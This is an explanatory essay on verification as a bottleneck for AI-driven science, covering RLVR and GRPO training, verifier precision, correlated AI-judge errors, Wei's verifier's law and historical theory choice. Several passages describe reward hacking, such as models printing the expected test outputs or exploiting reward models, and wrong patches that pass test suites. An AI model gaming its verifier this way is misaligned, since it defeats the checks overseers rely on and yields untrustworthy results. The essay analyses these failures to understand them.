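# Verification as a bottleneck for AI research: telling true hypotheses from false ones without reliable ground truth

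## What counts as checking a research result

Verifying a research result means finding out whether it is correct, for example by reading a proof line by line or rerunning a chemical reaction. This has become pressing in artificial intelligence because large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can now propose results in bulk. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that AI generates hypotheses far faster than older methods, and that the surplus could hold science back unless reliable checking keeps pace.

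Checking also matters earlier, while a model is still in training. The training method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming needs an automatic score for each of the model's attempts. The AI researcher Jason Wei has generalised this into a "verifier's law", which says roughly that AI will master whatever people can check. How well the law applies to research depends on what counts as a check and how often checks give the wrong answer.

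A hypothesis is a claim that is either true or false, such as that a theorem holds, that a compound kills a certain bacterium, or that a change to the training recipe improves a model. The ground truth is whether the claim is actually true, regardless of any test result or anyone's opinion. The generator is the model or person that proposes the hypothesis. The verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores it, such as a proof checker, a software test suite, a laboratory experiment, a second AI model or a peer reviewer. Verification is difficult mostly because a verifier's verdict can differ from the ground truth.

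### Proofs, experiments and opinions

The strictest checks are exact. A formal proof, for example, is written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check each step. If the program accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, and persuasive writing cannot hide a wrong step. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that the program cannot tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so it will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

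Empirical checks test a claim against something outside the system that generated it, such as a test suite, a simulator or a physical instrument. They are hard to game, but they verify less than they seem to. A passed software test shows only that the program behaves correctly on that input. If an equation predicts held-out measurements, it fits the data, but many other equations might fit the same data, so the check doesn't establish that the equation is the physical law.

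All other checks rely on the judgement of an expert or a trained model, and sometimes no better check is available. For example, if an AI system predicts the outcome of a clinical trial that nobody has run, a reader can confirm that the evidence it cites is real and that the inference is not obviously unsound, but there is no actual outcome to compare with the prediction.

Ding and colleagues rank these checks on eight levels, from proof assistants at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. The ranking depends on whether passing the check implies that the claim is true and whether the generator could pass without being right. They put an executable test well above a human expert because a smooth argument can mislead the expert. The order can easily reverse for a single claim, since a careful reader catches things that a thin test suite misses, so it is best read as a ranking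 of how well checks hold up against a generator that is trying to pass.

Parts of a single project can also be checked to different degrees. When an AI system runs a telescope, follow-up observations test its choice of where to point, because they either find something or don't. Nothing in the loop tests its interpretation of the spectrum. Ding and colleagues complain that, in the literature, the unchecked part of a system often gains credibility from the well-checked part.

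### How a model learns from a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scorer rates it, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. For language models, the scorer was at first usually a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. In *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Their roughly 30,000 training prompts were either maths problems with known answers or instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. The gains were fairly small, with the 8-billion-parameter model rising from 84.3% to 87.6% on a benchmark of grade-school maths.

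A result from the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used automatic checks to train a model that had only learned to continue text, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training goes round a loop. It starts with a question whose answer is on file, and the model writes a group of attempts at it, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The verifier scores each one. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer, which the model has to give in a fixed format, with the answer key; for programming, it runs the code against test cases. The training then works out how each attempt did relative to its group. If the group has $G$ attempts with scores $s_1, \dots, s_G$, attempt $i$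 gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}$$

which is its distance above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Last, the training adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less so. A cap limits how much credit one update can earn by shifting those probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. Then the next batch of questions comes up.

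Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong answer has the same large effect as a rare success if it is the only attempt the verifier accepts, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to such errors, a claim covered in a later section.

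DeepSeek introduced the comparison within a group before DeepSeek-R1, for a model called DeepSeekMath, and named it group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). GRPO removes the need for a second network used only to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. Lambert and colleagues had used an algorithm that needs that network. Their training stage now looks like a precursor of the reasoning models that followed, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

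The verifier in this loop depends on an answer key, which research lacks. Yegon Kim argues in an undated blog post, *Rethinking Verifiability*, that a program can check even competition mathematics, which people call checkable, only if it has the key. Without the key, judging a bare final answer is nearly as hard as solving the problem. The key is available during training but not when the model meets a new question, so this kind of training helps with new questions only if skill gained on questions with keys carries over to questions without them.

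The loop above also has a characteristic failure, reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. For example, a program might recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. The loop cannot distinguish this from a genuine solution, since both score 1, so it will make both more probable. Guo and colleagues avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs. They did use reward models for general helpfulness, where they had no rule to score by, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. They list tasks without a reliable verifier, such as writing, as an open problem for the method.

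### Why a fairly accurate verifier can pass mostly false results

Suppose a generator proposes $N$ hypotheses and a share $r$ of them are true. Two numbers describe the verifier. Its true positive rate $t$ is the share of correct results that it accepts, and its false positive rate $f$ is the share of incorrect results that it accepts. Of the $rN$ true hypotheses, $rtN$ get through. Of the $(1-r)N$ false ones, $(1-r)fN$ get through. The precision, meaning the share of accepted results that are correct, is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

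$$\text{precision} = \frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f}$$

The $N$ cancels, so producing more hypotheses of the same quality leaves precision where it was.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 hypotheses are true, and a verifier accepts 90% of the true ones. It then accepts 90 of the 100 true hypotheses, and the share of accepted hypotheses that are true depends almost entirely on $f$, the fraction of the 9,900 false ones it also accepts.

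| False positive rate | True results accepted | False results accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

The verifier in the top row judges 95% of hypotheses correctly, but about 85% of those it accepts are still false. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a verifier that rejected everything would be right 99% of the time. Catching more of the true results doesn't help much either, since raising $t$ from 90% to 100% increases the precision in the top row only from 15% to 17%.

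The argument is best known from medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same relation to published studies, with a study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) as $t$ and the significance threshold, usually 5%, as $f$. He wrote it in terms of the odds of a hypothesis being true, but the algebra is identical. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces the framework back to how doctors interpret diagnostic tests. One of Ioannidis's examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten are real. With 60% power, about six real links and 5,000 spurious ones are significant. A significant variant then has roughly a 0.12% chance of being real, twelve times the 0.01% chance it had before the study.

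Two more of his points apply to automated hypothesis generation. The first is that a field that is less selective about what it tests has a smaller $r$, and therefore lower precision. In the example above, if a less selective generator produced only 0.1% true hypotheses, the top row's 15% would fall to under 2% with the same verifier. The second is that bias, meaning anything in the design, analysis or reporting that turns a negative result into a positive one, also lowers precision. If bias converts a tenth of the negatives in the schizophrenia study, the chance that a finding is real drops by nearly two thirds. Reward hacking, like bias, raises $f$, and it raises it more the harder the generator optimises. A false positive rate measured on ordinary attempts may therefore not hold for attempts trained to pass.

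Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many suspect. But they called his proof partly circular because its model weakens the evidence any study can provide so much that low precision is inevitable. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, answered that their methods were practically the same as his and that credibility in his own examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%. They disagreed about what to put into the formula, which is also the hard part for AI research, because measuring $f$ requires a set of results already known to be false. An answer key supplies such a set for competition problems, but for open questions somebody has to do the slow checking first.

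### What a second check adds

Suppose every result that passes goes to a second verifier with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first one's. It passes 81 of the 90 true results and about 25 of the 495 false ones. Precision rises from 15% to about 77%, but nine more true results are lost.

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) expresses the relation in terms of odds. Each positive check multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by $t/f$, here 90/5, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99 after one check and 324 to 99 after two. A third independent positive check would raise precision to about 98%.

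A second verifier that makes exactly the same errors as the first adds nothing, because the same 585 results pass and precision stays at 15%. Real checks fall between this case and full independence. If a false result that passed the first verifier has a 50% chance of passing the second, instead of 5%, about 248 false results remain alongside the 81 true ones, and precision reaches only 25%.

Requiring both checks to pass also matters. If a result counts as confirmed when either of two independent checks accepts it, precision falls to about 9%, lower than with a single check. Rerunning a noisy test until it passes has this effect. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the general case for any number of studies and any number of positive results among them, and found that a few agreeing studies help a great deal. They also warned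 that selective reporting undoes the gain, and that much of what is called replication is a looser kind of supporting evidence.

For AI judges, researchers have measured how far from independent the errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is

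$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 and puts a ceiling of about 2.6 on a panel of any size. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time; independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

In that study, "right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, on sentences where people often disagree. About half of the unanimous mistakes involved the models seeing a contradiction where the majority did not, so some of this could be a shared convention about an ambiguous task. Mathematics avoids this problem because it has answer keys, but the pattern there is much the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers on a standard set of maths problems fool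 at least six of eight AI judges. On those problems, taking a majority vote over repeated judgements can lower precision, because the vote amplifies whatever most judges believe, and most of them believe the persuasive wrong answers are correct. Iyengar did not find this on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Using more varied AI judges helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which suggests using judges from different developers. But it also found that more accurate models share more errors, so good judges are the hardest to diversify. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of AI judge on grading answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and its errors largely overlapped with the language models' errors. The study could not determine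 why, though disagreement among the human graders may be part of the reason. A different kind of check, such as an experiment after a model's review, seems less likely to repeat the model's errors than another judge would be.

### Producing the right answer and picking it out

The precision formula also applies to repeated attempts at a single hard question. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 attempts. To be useful, though, it has to submit one answer, so something must pick out a correct one. Suppose the earlier verifier, with $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, checks every attempt, and the model submits a random one of those it accepts. The submitted answer is correct 15% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, at least one is almost certainly correct, but the submitted answer is still correct 15% of the time.

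Iyengar proves that this ceiling applies to any verifier that accepts or rejects. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate on a problem approaches the verifier's precision on that problem. If the false positive rate is zero, the ceiling disappears, and even a generator that is nearly always wrong becomes useful given enough attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same flattening in experiments. As the number of samples grew, the chance that at least one was correct kept rising, but the success of the usual ways of choosing an answer, majority voting and reward models, levelled off before 100 samples. In Iyengar's analysis of that study's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had a correct answer among its samples for 98% of a set of competition problems, while majority voting picked the right one for about 43%. Majority voting selects the model's most frequent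 answer, so it fails when the correct answer is rare. Current models do far better on such problems, so these percentages are out of date, but *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same pattern in a harder setting, and none of the selection methods tested there consistently closed the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it.

Researchers call this the generation-verification gap, but they use the term in two ways. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the chance that a correct answer is among the samples minus the chance that the system selects one, so a large gap means the system often fails to select a correct answer when it has one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a gap exists when a model recognises correct solutions more reliably than it produces them, which is useful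 because the model can then learn from its own judgments. A model can have both gaps at once, since it may be better at recognising correct answers than at producing them and still miss most of the correct ones in a large set of samples.

The verifiers in the geometry study were meant to pick out the right numerical answer. A blinded audit then examined the reasoning behind the correct answers they had selected, and the auditors could defend the derivation in only a small fraction of cases. This hardly matters in a competition that awards points for the number, but a research result usually needs the derivation as well. A check on final answers alone would have accepted all of these solutions.

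## The claim that AI masters whatever can be checked

A weak verifier limits what a model can gain from many attempts, but for some tasks a check takes seconds and is almost never wrong. Jason Wei's forecast concerns those tasks. His July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes far longer than checking a finished one. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

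Other tasks have no such gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei says many scientific hypotheses are also harder to check than to propose.

Work done beforehand can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem easy to mark, and good test cases save people from reading through the code. Writing the key requires solving the problem, but a programmer can often write tests without having a solution. For example, a test for a sorting program only has to confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. An open research question can have a test of this kind even though nobody can yet write its answer key.

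Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the verifier can check many solutions at once.
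4. Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei reasons that deep learning researchers have managed to optimise almost anything they could measure. A verifier lets a model practise a task, and if the verifier is fast and accurate, training can make many informative updates. The word "proportional" is loose, since Wei gives no unit for verifiability, but the mechanism is the training loop already described.

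That loop also shows why the last condition matters. A login page checks passwords quickly, at scale and without error, but a guess with one wrong character fails just like a random one. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a continuous score, which works if the model solves some of them, but the score stays at zero if it solves none. So the model needs partial credit or an occasional success as well as an easy check.

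The word "solvable" makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can say that any problem AI fails to solve was not solvable. But Wei adds a deadline. He believes that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His example is fitting 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, a problem Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on. Another version of the essay, which Wei posted alongside *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, extends the law to physical tasks, such as finding the best catalyst for a reaction, as long as people build equipment that measures the results quickly and at scale, which is the difficult part for much of laboratory science.

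### Two earlier and later versions

The idea is older than language models. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) proposed that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used chess as his example. IBM's Deep Blue checked each move by searching through what could follow, but it could not assess the human-tuned formula it used to score positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, by contrast, improved its own scoring formula. In a note written the day before, Sutton observed that knowledge is often short to state but complicated to verify, even when the claim is simply that there is a book on the table.

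Sutton described a limit, while Wei mostly describes what becomes possible once a check exists. Sutton also required the system to do the checking itself, so an answer key supplied by people would not meet his requirement.

In *Verifiability* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that ordinary software automates what programmers can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score. Karpathy expects slower progress on other tasks, where he thinks it has to come from imitating people or from skills that happen to generalise.

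### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite the law tend to treat three separate claims as one: AI learns checkable tasks sooner, it does not learn uncheckable ones, and the uncheckable part of research holds back research as a whole.

Wei supports the claim that AI learns checkable tasks sooner by pointing to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Most are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few uncheckable tasks to compare with. Better evidence would come from training the same model on the same task with and without a verifier, at equal cost. DeepSeek's large gain in competition mathematics is strong evidence that a good check can produce fast progress, but it doesn't show how much slower the alternatives are.

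Showing that AI does not learn uncheckable tasks is harder, because it requires measuring progress on tasks chosen for being hard to measure. One way would be to have experts grade several generations of models slowly and carefully, in enough detail to register partial progress, and to keep those grades out of training. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. A finer measure revealed a steady trend in what had looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest models got nowhere near a correct reproduction, so an automatic check would have had nothing to score, and people at the time would probably have concluded that nobody could verify the task. This is only one task, and people did eventually find a way to grade it, but it shows how a pass-or-fail test could make slow learning look like no learning.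 A later section covers Benjamin Todd's reply to the law, which is that verifiability is a matter of degree.

The claim that the uncheckable part holds research back depends on how researchers spend their time. If a share $u$ of a project goes to work that AI does not speed up, and AI makes the rest $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{u + (1-u)/s}$$

With $u$ at 20% and $s$ at 10, the project runs about 3.6 times faster. However large $s$ gets, the speedup never exceeds 5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Testing the claim would require a breakdown of real projects and evidence that their output levelled off as the checkable work got faster.

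The formula assumes that the amount of uncheckable work stays the same, and it might not. A laboratory that can afford only one experiment needs good judgement to choose it, but if experiments become cheap, it can run all ten candidates without debating which is best. The uncheckable work could also grow if results become easier to generate and people have more of them to review.

### Is checking easier than generating?

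Wei's law applies only to tasks that are easy to check, but people often defend the broader view that checking is easier than generating almost everywhere. This intuition comes partly from computer science. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. But NP includes only problems with quick checks by definition, so a difference between P and NP would not be evidence that most problems are quick to check.

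Critics of the broader view have a simple counterexample. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts. In a more practical case, multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Defenders reply that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer can reject any program that does not obviously halt, or ask for a proof along with it. Similarly, whoever multiplied the primes can supply them, which makes the check quick. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato also have a formal result on this side. They proved that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone else proposes when the set of possible statements is infinite, and that the two problems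 are equivalent when the set is finite.

The critics' stronger argument is that sending back anything suspicious works only if bad products look suspicious, and an adversary will search for ones that look fine. A programmer who wants to write secure software can stick to methods they understand, but someone checking a stranger's code has to rule out every flaw the stranger might have hidden. Critics add that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever gets past the verifier.

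Defenders accept that finding a hidden flaw can be very hard, but argue that confirming one is usually easy once somebody has found it. In some contests, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and a layperson can generally follow the trick after an explanation. A second AI system could therefore search for flaws while people check only what it reports. Critics reply that confirming flaws one by one never establishes that none are left. They also doubt that people would notice when they failed to understand a valid explanation. Defenders think one can look for such cases directly, by searching for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm.

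Software is an easier case for the defenders, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real. A supposed flaw in a research paper, such as an unmeasured difference between two groups of patients, often can't be demonstrated as decisively. How hard a claim is to check also depends on its type. One good experiment can show that a compound kills a bacterium, but showing that the compound is safe means ruling out many kinds of harm. These examples don't refute Wei, who says that some tasks are harder to check than to do, but they mean that the number of easily checked research tasks has to be established empirically and can't be deduced from P and NP.

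### Theories that took centuries to check

In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the idea that AI will excel at science because science is verifiable. He argues that people had no usable way to check the biggest ideas in science when those ideas were proposed.

His main example is the sun-centred astronomy that Copernicus published in 1543. According to Dwarkesh, it predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. It was also no simpler. Both models used epicycles, small circles added to a planet's main orbit to match its observed path, and Copernicus needed more of them because he had rejected Ptolemy's equant, an off-centre point from which a planet seems to move at a steady rate. A verifier that scored accuracy or simplicity would have ranked Ptolemy's model higher.

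Historians tend to rate Ptolemy's and Copernicus's models as about equally accurate, and they doubt the story that astronomers had spent centuries adding epicycles to Ptolemy's. This only partly weakens the example, because the training loop still would not have favoured Copernicus's model if the two were tied.

Copernicus did have better explanations than Ptolemy. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars. In Copernicus's model this happens whenever the Earth and another planet pass each other, while Ptolemy had to build it in. Copernicus's model also implied the phases of Venus that Galileo observed in 1610. But by then the astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a compromise, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the Earth, and it had both consequences too.

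To decide between Copernicus and Brahe, astronomers had to find out whether the Earth moves. If it does, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Friedrich Bessel first measured this shift, called stellar parallax, in 1838. Aristarchus had proposed a moving Earth in the third century BC, and Dwarkesh says that the Athenians dismissed the idea because it implied parallax, which would make the verification loop about 2,000 years long. Too little of the record survives for us to be confident about their reasons. The end date is also too late, because direct evidence that the Earth moves came in 1728, when James Bradley, who was looking for parallax, discovered that the Earth's motion changes the apparent direction of starlight over the year.

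Most astronomers had accepted a moving Earth before either measurement. This supports the more interesting half of Dwarkesh's argument, that scientists were using something other than a decisive test. When Dwarkesh asked the physicist Michael Nielsen what it was, Nielsen's partial answer was that Newton's theory explained the planets, falling objects and the tides with one set of ideas.

### Which assumption failed?

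Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret. In the 1840s, Uranus was off the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could have blamed the theory, but Adams and Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it should be. Observers found Neptune in September 1846, only 52 arcminutes (less than one degree) from the predicted position, as the philosopher of science Donald Gillies recounts. Mercury was also off its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, closer to the sun than Mercury. Nobody ever found it. Mercury's orbit was turning by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the excess without a new planet.

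The French physicist Pierre Duhem had identified the general problem, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* treats as its classic statement. A theory $T$ predicts an observation $O$ only with the help of other assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, such as the number of planets and the reliability of the telescope:

$$(T \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

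If $O$ does not happen, at least one item on the left is false, but the failure alone does not show which. The false item was the assumed number of planets in the case of Uranus, and Newton's theory in the case of Mercury. If a training loop had penalised Newton's theory for each failed prediction, the penalty would have been correct for Mercury but not for Uranus.

Scientists still have reasons for choosing one explanation over another. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan objects that philosophers have confused what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Someone can always rescue a theory by adding assumptions, but that doesn't make it reasonable to do so. Tulodziecki notes that in many historical cases, scientists could not decide between theories using the evidence they had, but new evidence eventually settled the question.

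The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging research programmes by their record over time. As the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lakatos, Imre* explains, a programme has a hard core of principles surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that scientists can revise. It is progressive if its revisions lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. Proposing Neptune was progressive because it told astronomers where to look. Proposing Vulcan also told them where to look, so the two proposals differed only in how the search turned out.

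Lakatos did not say when scientists should abandon a degenerating programme. Paul Feyerabend called the method "anarchism in disguise" for this reason, according to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*. A grader could apply Lakatos's standard to a finished episode but would struggle to turn it into a reward for a decision a researcher has to make today.

Dwarkesh's example of the chemist William Prout shows how long the wait can be. In 1815 Prout observed that atomic weights seemed to be whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's was about 35.5. His followers suspected impure samples, but no chemical reaction removed the supposed impurity, and better measurements moved the figure to 35.46, which looked even less like a simple fraction. The explanation, which came about a century later, is that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. Roughly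 three parts of weight 35 to one part of weight 37 average 35.5.

Prout claimed that the atomic weights of the elements are all whole multiples of hydrogen's. They are not, so a verifier would have been correct to reject the claim as he stated it. But the claim contained an idea close to the truth, and for most of a century more accurate checks made that idea look worse, so low noise, Wei's fourth condition, would not have helped.

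Dwarkesh concludes that nobody can easily train AI to make big conceptual breakthroughs, and that a society of AI scientists would need stubborn individuals who pursue different programmes for decades. Current models' ideas may be too similar for this. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models for new hypotheses that would extend published papers. On a set of materials-science papers, taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. They also cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases. Prout's followers were stubborn too, but they tried to explain the chlorine evidence against their hypothesis.

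The historical cases do not contradict Wei's law, because choosing between theories in 1543 met few of his conditions. They also don't show that AI cannot learn to choose between theories, since human scientists learned to do it without an automatic score, presumably through the imitation and generalisation that Karpathy mentions. Nielsen worries that such habits may not transfer. He told Dwarkesh that science gets stuck exactly where the methods that worked before stop applying.

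### How much research involves choosing a theory

Dwarkesh picked some of the most famous upheavals in science, but most research is more ordinary. A typical project tests whether a compound kills a bacterium or a new training recipe lowers a model's error. Even in the search for Neptune, once Le Verrier had done the calculation, astronomers only had to point a telescope at a patch of sky. One reader replied to Dwarkesh that some of the most valuable experiments in biology are also fairly quick.

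Duhem's problem does arise in ordinary projects, however. Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for solid battery electrolytes, the materials that carry ions between electrodes. Suppose a simulation predicts that a material will conduct well, but the laboratory sample conducts badly. The simulation may have modelled the forces between atoms wrongly, the boundaries between crystal grains may be blocking the ions, or the electrical contacts may have distorted the measurement. A system rewarded only for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard the material when it should have fixed the simulation. A battery laboratory, unlike the astronomers of 1543, can test each of these explanations separately, even if making a new sample takes months.

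The goal can also change during an investigation. A group trying to maximise conductivity may discover that the material reacts with the electrode and decide that stability matters more. Bisht and colleagues argue that this makes a fixed reward unsuitable for the whole investigation, although it can suit individual steps. They recommend training on scientific simulators, which would supply many scores quickly. A model trained that way would also learn the simulator's mistakes, unless someone kept comparing it with experiments.

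Nobody has counted how much research consists of choosing between theories, and the number of papers would be a poor guide to how important those choices are. Neural networks, which come up in the replies to Dwarkesh's essay, are an example. For years they performed worse than rival methods, so most researchers ignored them, while a few kept working on them until much larger networks succeeded. Almost every experiment in that history had a measurable result, but the important choice was whether to continue after bad results.

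## Training a model on rewards that are sometimes wrong

In most training runs, the verifier sometimes gives the wrong verdict on a question with a clear answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and found such errors in every common kind of verifier. Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of those had used an unexpected language, format or notation. Software tests tend to err by accepting incorrect code. An automated attacker found patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks. Language models used as graders also tend to be too lenient.

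The damage depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the errors.

### Random errors

Suppose the errors are random, so the true positive rate $t$ and the false positive rate $f$ stay the same whatever an answer looks like. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer then earns $t$ on average and an incorrect one earns $f$. If a share $a$ of the model's attempts are correct, the average reward is $at + (1-a)f$, and subtracting it gives each type's average advantage:

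$$\text{correct: } (1-a)(t-f) \qquad\qquad \text{incorrect: } -a(t-f)$$

If a verifier accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong answers at rate $f$, the difference $t-f$ is called Youden's $J$. When $J$ is positive, training makes correct answers more probable, but more slowly the smaller $J$ is. When $J$ is zero, the rewards favor neither correct nor wrong answers on average. When $J$ is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, and training makes the model worse.

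The verifier in the earlier precision example had $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, so its gap is 0.85, close to the maximum of 1. When only 1% of hypotheses were true, about 85% of what it accepted was false, but it could still work well for training. It is 18 times as likely to reward a correct answer as any given wrong one, and its mistaken rewards are spread over many different wrong answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how this plays out under GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier. If $p$ is the share of incorrect attempts at a question and $\tau$ is training time,

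$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $t-f$ can change the sign. As long as it is positive, the equation takes the model to the same final accuracy as a perfect verifier would, and noise affects only how long that takes. Rad and colleagues estimate that a gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed.

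The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and about 10,000 Python problems. Each setting had a fixed rate of randomly flipped verdicts and was run five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| Correct answers accepted ($t$) | Incorrect answers accepted ($f$) | $t-f$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
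| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The runs don't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because they all stopped after two passes through the data.

In the two settings with a gap of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The equation explains this for the start of training. At 12.8% accuracy, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.44 if the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers and 0.19 if it accepts none, so the model learns less than half as fast in the first case. Late in training, the equation predicts that accepting wrong answers does less harm, because the last errors disappear faster when the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Rad and colleagues cite this late-stage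 prediction as support for their result, but it is the opposite of what they found.
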